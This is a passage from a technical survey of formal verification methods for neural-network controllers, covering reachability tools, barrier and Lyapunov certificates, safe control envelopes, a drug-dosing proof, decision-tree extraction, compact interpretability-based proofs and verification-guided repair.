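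With the middle choice, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property for the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. CORA and CROWN-Reach also tried the worst choice and proved the property only for the slowest descent. That proof doesn't quite establish the original property, because the choice that closes the gap fastest now isn't necessarily the worst over ten seconds. A different choice could lead the network to give worse advice later.

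For the two faster descents, no advice could have satisfied the property for every starting position. If the pilot starts 129 feet above the other aircraft, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately begins the strongest climb the benchmark allows, the gap still falls to 99.5 feet after two seconds. At that point the aircraft are 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so the violation is not yet a near-collision. The networks may still resolve the conflict in time, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they do.

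### Branch and bound over several cycles

The methods above usually compute the set of reachable states for one cycle before they begin the next. A tool can instead treat several cycles as one large calculation, which lets it trace a late state back to the starting state. Earlier tools did this with mixed-integer programming, which became very slow on larger problems and required ReLU controllers.

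*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents a faster method called CLIPPER. It encloses each nonlinear term of the physics between two linear functions, much as bound propagation encloses a ReLU. This lets CLIPPER combine the controller and the physics over all cycles into one graph and pass linear bounds through it. CLIPPER first computes a simple box for each cycle. If those boxes are too large to prove the property, it carries linear bounds back through the cycles to preserve the connections between them. It can also split the problem by dividing the range of a state variable in any cycle or by fixing a neuron as on or off.

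The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from nine ARCH-COMP benchmarks and counted ten as solved, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. In four of CLIPPER's ten, the property appears to be false, and a tool only had to compute the reachable sets to get credit. Of the eight properties that hold, CLIPPER proved six, only one more than CORA. Both tools failed on the quadrotor and docking problems.

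The speedup over the mixed-integer tools is much larger. On the unicycle benchmark, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took over an hour and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours. CORA took 13 seconds, and its final sets were usually smaller than CLIPPER's. CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which overestimate the reachable states when the car turns (the wrapping effect).

With the same number of subproblems, splitting later cycles as well as the starting set made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on the two benchmarks that the researchers tried, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer. CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split. Only seven of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the physics. For small controllers like this one, a better network verifier alone may therefore do little to improve the result.

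These tests used a simplified form of the physics. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with steps of length $\delta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta f(x_t, u_t)$$

The stepped version of a problem treats the rate of change as constant during each step, which can change the answer. The single pendulum's property fails in the stepped version, although three tools proved it for continuous motion in the competition. The simplification also affects the comparison between tools, because CROWN-Reach had no mode for stepped physics and the researchers had to modify it. The modified tool solved four of the 12 problems in their test, far fewer than its competition results would suggest.

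### Cameras and other large inputs

All the systems described so far give their controllers a few numbers, such as speed and distance. A camera gives thousands or millions of pixel values, and no simple formula describes the image it will record from a given position, because light, weather and dirt on the lens all affect it. The tool therefore can't compute the set of possible images the way it computes the network's outputs.

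One solution is to leave out the images and assume a limit on the error in the position that the vision system reports. The controller then receives $x + e$ instead of the true position $x$, where $e$ can take any value within the limit at any time. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and estimates its position on the runway from a wing-mounted camera. They took the limits from the errors on a test set of simulated images. They could prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds with limits that covered 99.68 per cent of those errors, but not with limits that covered 99.7 per cent.

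The remaining errors matter because the controller uses many images. At ten images per second, an error outside the limits would occur about every 30 seconds if errors in service were independent and similar to those in the test set. One such error wouldn't necessarily cause an accident, since the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. But the proof no longer applies once such an error occurs, and real images may produce larger errors than simulated ones.

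Lin and colleagues also analyzed a lunar rover that loses track of its position while its headlights are off. They assumed its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark. For a simpler, non-neural controller, they compared the worst-case analysis with 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. The simulations missed many states from which a collision was possible.

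Researchers can also put a model of the camera into the loop. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric models work well in structured settings such as runways and marked lanes, but less well elsewhere. The alternative is a generator, a network trained to produce an image for each state. Bounds on the generated images add error in every cycle, so tools often divide the starting set into many small pieces. The method in *Action-Guided Reachability* chooses splits that separate states where the controller's actions differ most. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds latent variables, extra inputs that let the model produce different observations from the same state. Its method combines a search for counterexamples with forward and backward analysis for each piece of the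 starting set.

Images make the problem much harder, even for an emergency-braking system with linear physics and only two state variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. A generator with four latent variables supplies the images. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided after 374 GPU-hours. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided. It settled some by physics alone, because drag would stop the car in time even if the network never braked. Where a safety proof depends on analysing the network, it covers only images that the generator can produce. If a real camera records something different, such as glare from a low sun, the car may not brake as the proof predicts.

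## Proving safety and stability for all time

Reachability proofs cover a limited time, such as five seconds of cruise control. To prove that a system stays safe forever, one can look for a function of the state that changes in the same direction at every step. A proof that it does so for one arbitrary step holds for any number of steps.

Take the cart from the preceding section that reads its position every half second, so that $x' = 0.5x$, and let $V(x) = x^2$. Then

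$$V(x') - V(x) = 0.25x^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2$$

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so the cart gets closer at every step. The proof doesn't require computing where it will be after 10 or 10,000 cycles. If the controller reads the position only every three seconds, then $x' = -2x$, and the cart ends each cycle twice as far from the target. $V$ rises by $3x^2$, so the proof fails.

### Conditions on a single step

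Let $g(x)$ be the next state of the closed loop. A set $S$ is invariant if

$$x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ g(x) \in S$$

A set of states $S$ is invariant if a run that starts in $S$ never leaves it. If an invariant set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. The set of all safe states usually isn't invariant. For example, a car five metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't brake in time. The proof needs a smaller set that leaves out such states.

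A barrier certificate describes this smaller set by the sign of a function $B$:

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every unsafe state}$$
$$B(x) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ B(g(x)) \le 0$$

If the cart starts within one metre of the target and must stay within two, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ meets all three conditions. But it doesn't show that the cart approaches the target.

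A Lyapunov function does show this. For a target state $x^*$, Li and colleagues require

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) - V(x) \le -\kappa V(x)$$

for some $\kappa > 0$. The cart satisfies this with $\kappa = 0.75$.

Network verifiers usually check such conditions on a box of states, and a run might leave the box while $V$ is still falling. The verifier therefore has to prove, for every $x$ in a box $D$ and a chosen level $\rho$, that

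$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in D\big)$$

The states in $D$ with $V(x) < \rho$ then form an invariant set, and every run that starts there settles at the target. For continuous-time systems, the condition uses the rate of change of $V$ instead of the difference between steps. For these systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target, where the condition is hard to check, so they prove only that the system enters that region and stays there.

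*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines safety and progress in one function, $V$. This function must be at most $\beta$ on the starting states and at least $\alpha$ on the unsafe states, with $\alpha > \beta$. It must also fall by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ per step from every state outside the goal where $V(x) \le \beta$. If the cart's goal is to come within 0.1 metres of the target, $V(x) = x^2$ works with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0075$. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, the cart must reach the goal within about 130 cycles, though it actually needs at most four.

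### Searching for a certificate

For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable function. Counterexample-guided synthesis searches for one:

1. A program chooses a candidate, often a small neural network, and trains it on sampled states until none of them violates the conditions.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that does violate them.
3. If the verifier finds one, the program adds it and some nearby states to the training data and trains again.
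4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists, or when time runs out.

Consider a system with two state variables:

$$x' = 0.5x + y, \qquad y' = 0.5y$$

It settles at zero, because $y$ halves at every step and $x$ then does the same. Suppose the search tries functions of the form $V = x^2 + cy^2$, starting with $c = 1$. The verifier returns the state $(0, 1)$, which moves to $(1, 0.5)$ and raises $V$ from 1 to 1.25. With $c = 1.5$, that state no longer causes a problem, but $(1, 1)$ moves to $(1.5, 0.5)$ and raises $V$ from 2.5 to 2.625. With $c = 4$, the change in $V$ is

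$$-(0.5x - y)^2 - 0.5x^2 - y^2$$

which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the search is over.

It doesn't matter how the program found the function, because the final check covers every state in the region. The check also involves only one step. In simulations by Mandal and colleagues, spacecraft controllers needed an average of 50 steps or more to dock, so a direct proof of docking would have to include at least 50 copies of the network.

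The search can also fail. If it had covered only values of $c$ up to 1.5, it would have found nothing, even though the system is stable. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. The controller may be faulty, the chosen form of $V$ may be too simple, or the verifier may have run out of time. Lin and colleagues point out that one kind of barrier function designed for errors in the measured state may not exist if those errors are too large.

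### Fixed controllers and retrained controllers

When the search changes only $V$, the controller stays the same and the proof is post hoc. Mandal and colleagues cite several earlier methods of this kind, including some that use SMT solvers to check a certificate for one specific controller. Many other methods retrain the controller along with the certificate. This makes the search easier, because the program can remove a violation by changing the system's behavior, but the resulting proof applies to the new controller and not to the original.

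Mandal and colleagues retrained both networks, a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30, for a version of the spacecraft-docking problem in the preceding section. They tried five starting regions. The smallest extended one metre from the target in each direction, and the largest extended five metres. They made five attempts per region and allowed 12 hours for each. The standard method succeeded once in 25 attempts, on the smallest region.

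The researchers then fixed the certificate's values by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, so that the network had to learn only the rest. This extended the largest certified region to three metres in each direction. They then trained a chain of controllers, each of which brings the spacecraft into a region where the next one can take over. With five controllers they reached 11 metres in a little under six hours. Even this region is small, since the competition's version of the problem starts about 100 metres away, judging by its speed limit. The final system also needs five networks and a rule for switching between them, whereas the researchers began with a single network.

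Certified training also changes the controller, but it can make verification easier. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that they could verify a model from certified training five times faster than one from counterexample-guided training.

### From a safe envelope to a property of the network

Engineers often know which actions are safe for a machine, even if they don't know which is best. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this knowledge to verify a fixed controller. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions the controller may take in each state.

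A small example from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, fits the cart. Suppose the cart starts at a positive position and must never reach 0. The controller sets the speed $u$ and runs again after at most $T$ seconds. The envelope allows any speed for which

$$x + Tu > 0$$

Until the next reading, the cart's position lies between $x$ and $x + Tu$. Both are positive, so its position is still positive when the controller runs again, and the same argument applies to the next cycle. This proves that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe for all time.

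What remains is a question about the network $\pi$ alone:

$$x > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ x + T\pi(x) > 0$$

The cart's network computes $\pi(x) = -x$, so the expression on the right equals $(1 - T)x$. The property holds for $T = 0.5$ and fails for $T = 3$. An ordinary network verifier can check the property without simulating the loop.

For a real machine, the method has four steps:

1. An expert describes the physics and the envelope in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. The expert then proves the envelope safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using an invariant.
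2. A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the permitted actions.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's action breaks the formula.
4. If no such state exists, the network takes only actions that the envelope allows, so the safety proof applies to it too.

Most of the human work is in the first step, but one envelope can serve many networks. The third step is hard because stopping distances and similar quantities make the formula nonlinear, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, Mosaic, that replaces curves with straight pieces and then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. It also avoids repeated work. Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries for the aircraft problem below, where a simple rewriting could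 have produced up to 39 trillion.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLU neurons. They reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. The analysis covered cases where the other aircraft always flew level, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision.

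| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
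| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then suddenly to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. Within the limits of the analysis, the tool lists every unsafe region, which could help developers retrain the networks or decide where a fallback should take over.

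The two positive results exclude the advisory "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two cases as well. The system switches networks when its advice changes, so a proof for the whole system would need all eight cases to pass.

A network that fails the check can still operate under supervision. Prebet and colleagues explain that software can test each action against the ModelPlex formula at runtime and replace any forbidden action with a fallback, such as braking. The software requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works even if nobody outside the company can obtain the weights.

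### A drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high.

Their model treats the body as a single volume. At time $t$ after an oral dose $D$, the concentration is

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

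where $k_a$ describes how fast the body absorbs the drug, $k_e$ how fast it eliminates it, and $V_d$ the volume through which it spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses, which the patient receives every 12 hours. The property is that this total never exceeds a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however many doses the patient receives.

Let $K$ be the peak concentration that one unit of the drug causes in a given patient. If the current concentration is $c$ and the network chooses the dose $f(c)$, it is enough to prove

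$$c + K f(c) \ \le\ C_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose the limit is 30 milligrams per litre, the current concentration is 22, and each 100 milligrams of the drug adds at most 2. The network may then give at most 400 milligrams.

The researchers proved in Rocq that this condition on a single dose is sufficient. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so once the patient receives a new dose, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, which keeps the total within the limit until the next decision. The same reasoning applies to every later dose. The exponentials appear only in this part of the proof. For a given patient, $K$ is a constant, so the condition on the network is linear.

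The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its inputs are the drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Sirman and colleagues trained it on data from 50 simulated patients. They wrote the property in Vehicle, a specification language that produces both queries for the network verifier Marabou and a matching statement for Rocq. Marabou checked the network for ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, and fixed ranges of the other inputs. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it.

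The Rocq proof covers any patient who fits the model, but each Marabou query uses fixed numbers for $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V_d$, so a patient with different values needs a new check. Marabou also can't handle the strict inequalities that appear when it negates the property. The researchers therefore treated concentrations above 99 per cent of the limit separately. In that range, the network must choose a dose below a tiny threshold. The proof counts such a dose as zero, so the equipment that delivers the drug would have to treat it as zero too.

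The printed theorem also has a gap. It uses the patient's initial drug concentration to choose the first dose but leaves it out of the total. The same argument should cover this initial amount, provided it only falls, but the theorem doesn't state this.

The property also doesn't require the network to treat the infection. Sirman and colleagues built the network to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats the infection.

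### When the model of the physical system is wrong

A proof for all time depends on the equations remaining correct for all time. In Vancomycert, kidney damage during treatment could break this assumption, because damaged kidneys eliminate the drug more slowly. If $k_a$ is 1 per hour and $k_e$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the peak from each dose rises by about 10 per cent. The 400-milligram dose in the example above would then add as much as 8.8 milligrams per litre instead of 8, and the total could exceed the limit. A model of oral doses is also a poor match for the treatment of severe infections, because hospitals usually give vancomycin for these into a vein, as the gut absorbs very little of it.

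Before anyone drove a car, Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch between the written specification and the training simulator in a published case study of a network that controls a car on a highway. For a single lane, they proved that an envelope prevents collisions on trips of any length, even if the controller's reaction time and braking force vary within limits. The specification said that the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator used to train the supplied networks, however, "brake" only lowered the target speed by one step. If a car travelling at speed 10 with a target of 20 took this action, its target would drop to 15 and it would accelerate.

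The envelope's guarantee did not apply to those networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new one whose actions matched the specification. The verifier showed that this network was also unsafe, and the researchers reproduced 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment. Braking would have prevented at least one of them.

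## Checking a simpler model extracted from the network

When a network is too complex to verify directly, researchers can sometimes replace it with a finite table of states, a decision tree or another model that a tool or a person can follow. Proving a property of the replacement is usually easier, but the proof may not apply to the original network, which may fail in any state where it chooses a different action.

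### Model checking a policy on a grid

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, and researchers call it a policy. Suppose a policy network steers a robot across six cells, starting at A:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | Goal |
| D | Hole | E |

The network outputs "right" in A and B, and "up" in D. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot slips down one cell, or stays put if it is in the bottom row.

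Once the network's choices are fixed, only chance determines what happens next. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each one to the next. If $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities of reaching the goal without falling into the hole from each cell, then

$$p_A = 0.9\,p_B + 0.1\,p_D, \qquad p_B = 0.9, \qquad p_D = 0.9\,p_A + 0.1\,p_D$$

The last equation gives $p_D = p_A$, so $p_A = 0.81 + 0.1\,p_A$, which makes $p_A$ exactly 0.9. Simulations would only estimate this number. A probabilistic model checker solves the same kind of equations for much larger chains. Its users often write the property in PCTL, a logic for the probability of events over time:

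$$P_{\ge 0.85}(\lnot\text{hole}\ \ U\ \ \text{goal})$$

The property requires that, with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hole until it reaches the goal. The policy satisfies this property but would violate it if the threshold were 0.95.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Dennis Gross, 2026) uses the tool COOL-MC to build such a chain from a policy network. COOL-MC begins in the initial state, runs the network in every state it reaches, and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to. In the example, it would not need to run the network in E. Because the chain contains the network's actual choices, the result holds for the network, provided the model of the environment is correct. If the network chooses an action that is unavailable in some state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order.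 The result covers the network together with this rule, so a robot that handles unavailable actions differently needs a new check.

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a tool has to group them into cells. Suppose the cart from the earlier sections starts less than 4 metres to the positive side of its target and reads its position every 0.2 seconds. Its next position is $x' = 0.8x$. With cells one metre wide, positions between 3 and 4 lead to positions between 2.4 and 3.2, so the tool records two possible transitions from this cell, one to the cell below and one back to itself.

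The model checker can prove that the cart never gets 4 metres away, because no recorded transition leads there. It can't prove that the cart comes within one metre of the target, because the recorded transitions would let it stay between 3 and 4 forever. The real cart leaves that cell after at most two steps. If the tool splits the cell at 3.5, the upper half leads to positions between 2.8 and 3.2, and the lower half to positions between 2.4 and 2.8. Neither half leads back to itself, so the transitions no longer let the cart stay between 3 and 4 forever.

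A finite model of this kind is an over-approximation, so a counterexample found in it may be impossible in the real system. A safety proof carries over to the real system only if the tool has recorded every possible transition. Because a network can output different actions at different points in one cell, the tool has to bound the network's output over the whole cell. If it runs the network only at the centre, it may miss a transition, and the proof then covers only the simplified model.

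### How VIPER extracts a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the state, such as whether a pole is leaning to the right, with an action at the end of each path. Solvers handle small trees easily because each path is a short list of inequalities.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network:

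1. The network controls the system in simulation, and VIPER records each state together with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the training set.
4. The tree controls the system in simulation. VIPER records the states it visits, along with the action that the network would have taken in each.
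5. VIPER adds these records to the others and repeats steps 2 to 4. At the end, it returns the best tree it has found.

Step 4 is necessary because a tree's small mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits. DAGGER, an earlier method, already did this. VIPER's main addition is the weighting in step 2:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the total reward expected from following the network throughout. On an empty road, steering slightly left or right might give totals of 100 and 99, so the weight is 1. At the edge of a cliff, the totals might be 100 and 0, so the weight is 100. The tree can then be small and still choose correctly in the states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

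On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. Both trees used positions and speeds as input instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues calculated how much a state could change before the VIPER tree chose a different action, which took less than 3 seconds for each of five states. For the same calculation on a neural network, Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The comparison is rough because the researchers had trained that network separately from the one the tree imitated.

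They also tried to prove that a tree with only 31 nodes never loses a simpler version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The proof had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument would then apply to every later return, so the proof would cover games of any length. The tree had played 50 games without a miss, but the SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

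The original network did not fail in this case, so the fault came from the extraction. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, and Z3 proved that the new tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem. Each check took about 5 seconds.

The results for a cart that balances a pole were weaker. A tree with three nodes kept the pole up in every trial, but the safety proof covered only ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor its tree was stable. To prove stability, the researchers had to extract a new tree from a conventional controller.

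A tree that a solver can verify may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this, since a person can trace the rules that led to one action but can't work through a whole deep tree unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

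### Deploying the tree or bounding its error

If engineers deploy the tree, the proof applies to the system that runs, and the network was used only to train the tree. Deploying the tree may reduce performance. In a simulated running task, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned about 4 per cent less reward than the network.

If the network stays in use, someone has to prove how far its output can differ from the replacement's. Suppose a complicated network sets the cart's speed $u$, and a verifier proves that $u$ always lies within 0.1 of the simple rule $-x$. With a reading every half second, the next position satisfies

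$$|x'| \ \le\ 0.5\,|x| + 0.05$$

A cart that starts within one metre of the target therefore stays within one metre and eventually settles within about 0.1 metres. The proof applies to the original network because it allows for every permitted difference between the network and the simpler model. But that difference must stay within the limit of 0.1 throughout the region, and proving this still requires a network verifier.

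A high rate of agreement on test data is not enough to show that an extracted model will match its network throughout a run. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from networks that control teams of five to seven simulated drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of test states. At that rate, each tree would disagree with its network about four times in a run of 200 steps.

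The researchers translated the trees into a model and checked it with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Of the 18 properties they checked, 16 held, including a limit of 1 per cent on the probability of a collision, which was 0.3 per cent in the model. Modelling all the drones together would have produced too many states, so the researchers analyzed them in pairs and added up the collision probabilities. The sum can't be lower than the true probability that any two drones collide, as long as the figure for each pair is correct. But those figures depend on how the other drones behave, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

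For seven drones, the model gave a collision probability of 0.41 per cent, and simulations of the original networks gave 0.38 per cent. This close agreement is useful evidence about the networks, but not a proof. Farooq and Iqbal also calculate a worst-case additional error of 1.68 percentage points, which would raise the model's figure to about 2.1 per cent, twice the limit, yet they mistakenly conclude that the total would remain well below 1 per cent.

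### Proofs guided by an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned by studying its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A transformer computes how much attention to give each input item and combines the items accordingly.

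There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the models answered 99.92 per cent of them correctly on average. Because the models made some mistakes, the researchers proved a lower bound on the share of inputs that a model answers correctly.

The models give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets almost 12 times as much attention as 38.

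This explanation reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. The model's output depends on a weighted average over the four numbers, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For the input 7, 12, 40, 25, a proof only has to check inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 25, and fill the other two places with copies of a single number, trying each number in turn. Each case is then a combination of three numbers, and there are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, of these.

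Examining only two numbers at a time and assuming the worst about the rest makes the proofs even shorter. The resulting bounds can be very pessimistic because, as in interval arithmetic, bounding terms separately ignores that two terms may depend on the same number and partly cancel. Grouping such terms before bounding them reduced this pessimism.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
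|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without the grouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof in the table needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, with a small loss of accuracy. Moving to the third proof saves much less work and lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for models that matched the explanation more closely.

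These guarantees apply to the original network, unlike a result about an extracted tree. Each proof combines a mathematical argument that holds for any model with this architecture and a calculation on the actual weights. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee becomes weak but not false. One simplified calculation guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Part of the attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, and the researchers could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and lose little. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

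*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to small networks that learn algebraic operations. The paper's new explanation of these networks gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a proof's length measures the explanation's simplicity and its bound measures the explanation's accuracy.

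In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in several layers of the first as a combination of a few features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error of this description at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \ \le\ K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

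where $K_l$ limits how much the layer can magnify an existing error and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. With $K_l = 2$ and $\delta_l = 0.1$, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. The researchers obtained useful bounds for single layers of a language model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model, which is tiny compared with current large language models.

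*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verification to search for a circuit, a small part of a network, that provably agrees with the full network over a continuous region of inputs. A person can then study the circuit and apply the conclusions to the full network within that region.

### Repairing a controller after a counterexample

Correcting one fault can introduce another. In Dennis Gross's experiments, language models wrote the weights of small policy networks without training them. In one run, a language model edited the weights so that the policy matched a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4 per cent, but the policy no longer met its safety requirement. The language model edited the weights again after feedback from the model checker, and the policy passed. One weight can affect the network's output in many states, so the model checker has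 to examine the whole policy after each edit.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method called ReachECO that changes the controller only in selected cells. It works on controllers that give the same output everywhere in a cell:

1. ReachECO computes the reachable states, one control cycle at a time, until an action might lead to an unsafe state.
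2. It tries other actions in the cell where this happens. If none is safe, it goes back one cycle and looks for an earlier change.
3. A solver chooses one action for each affected cell, so that all the repairs work together and the controller stays close to the original.
4. ReachECO adds these corrections as a patch, which leaves the output in all other cells unchanged.
5. It repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest cycle that the patch could affect.

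ReachECO returns a repaired controller only if this analysis succeeds up to a chosen time limit or finds that the set of reachable states has stopped growing. In the second case, the proof holds for all time.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on five cruise-control policies that follow a car moving at constant speed. Before the repair, between 12 and 33 per cent of simulated runs ended in a collision. Afterwards none did, and the proof covered all time. Other methods changed the controllers' behaviour more or produced no proof:

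| Method | Proved safe | Time | States where the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, told which states make a crash unavoidable | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, told only what counts as a crash | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining a cell-based controller on counterexamples | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network on counterexamples | Yes | 29 min | 48% |
| Adding a local patch to a ReLU network | Not checked | 88 s | 1% |
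| Retraining a ReLU network with a safety reward | No | 47 s | 41% |

The ReLU network that received the local patch was safer to begin with than the cell-based controllers, which partly explains why it needed so few changes. The verifier couldn't handle the patched architecture, so nobody proved the patched network safe.

After the repair, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and all five controllers scored higher. But the reward drops by 2,000 points for each collision, so it's hard to tell from the increase whether the repaired controllers drive more or less smoothly. The benchmark also allows braking at 100 metres per second squared, more than ten times what an ordinary car can manage.

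ReachECO also succeeded on spacecraft docking, a task for which no entry to the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could verify the full starting region. It proved three controllers safe until they docked, from a larger starting region than the competition's, in 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in only five cells. The third had been unsafe in about a quarter of simulated runs from that region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, and the controller's average reward rose slightly. After repair, all three scored 1 to 3 per cent below the competition's ordinary neural controller. That controller has still not been proved safe, because Kresse and colleagues trained new cell-based controllers instead of repairing it.

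In the last test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. It did so safely in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The simulated runs almost never entered some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the analysis may have been too conservative, in which case ReachECO may have replaced actions that were already safe.

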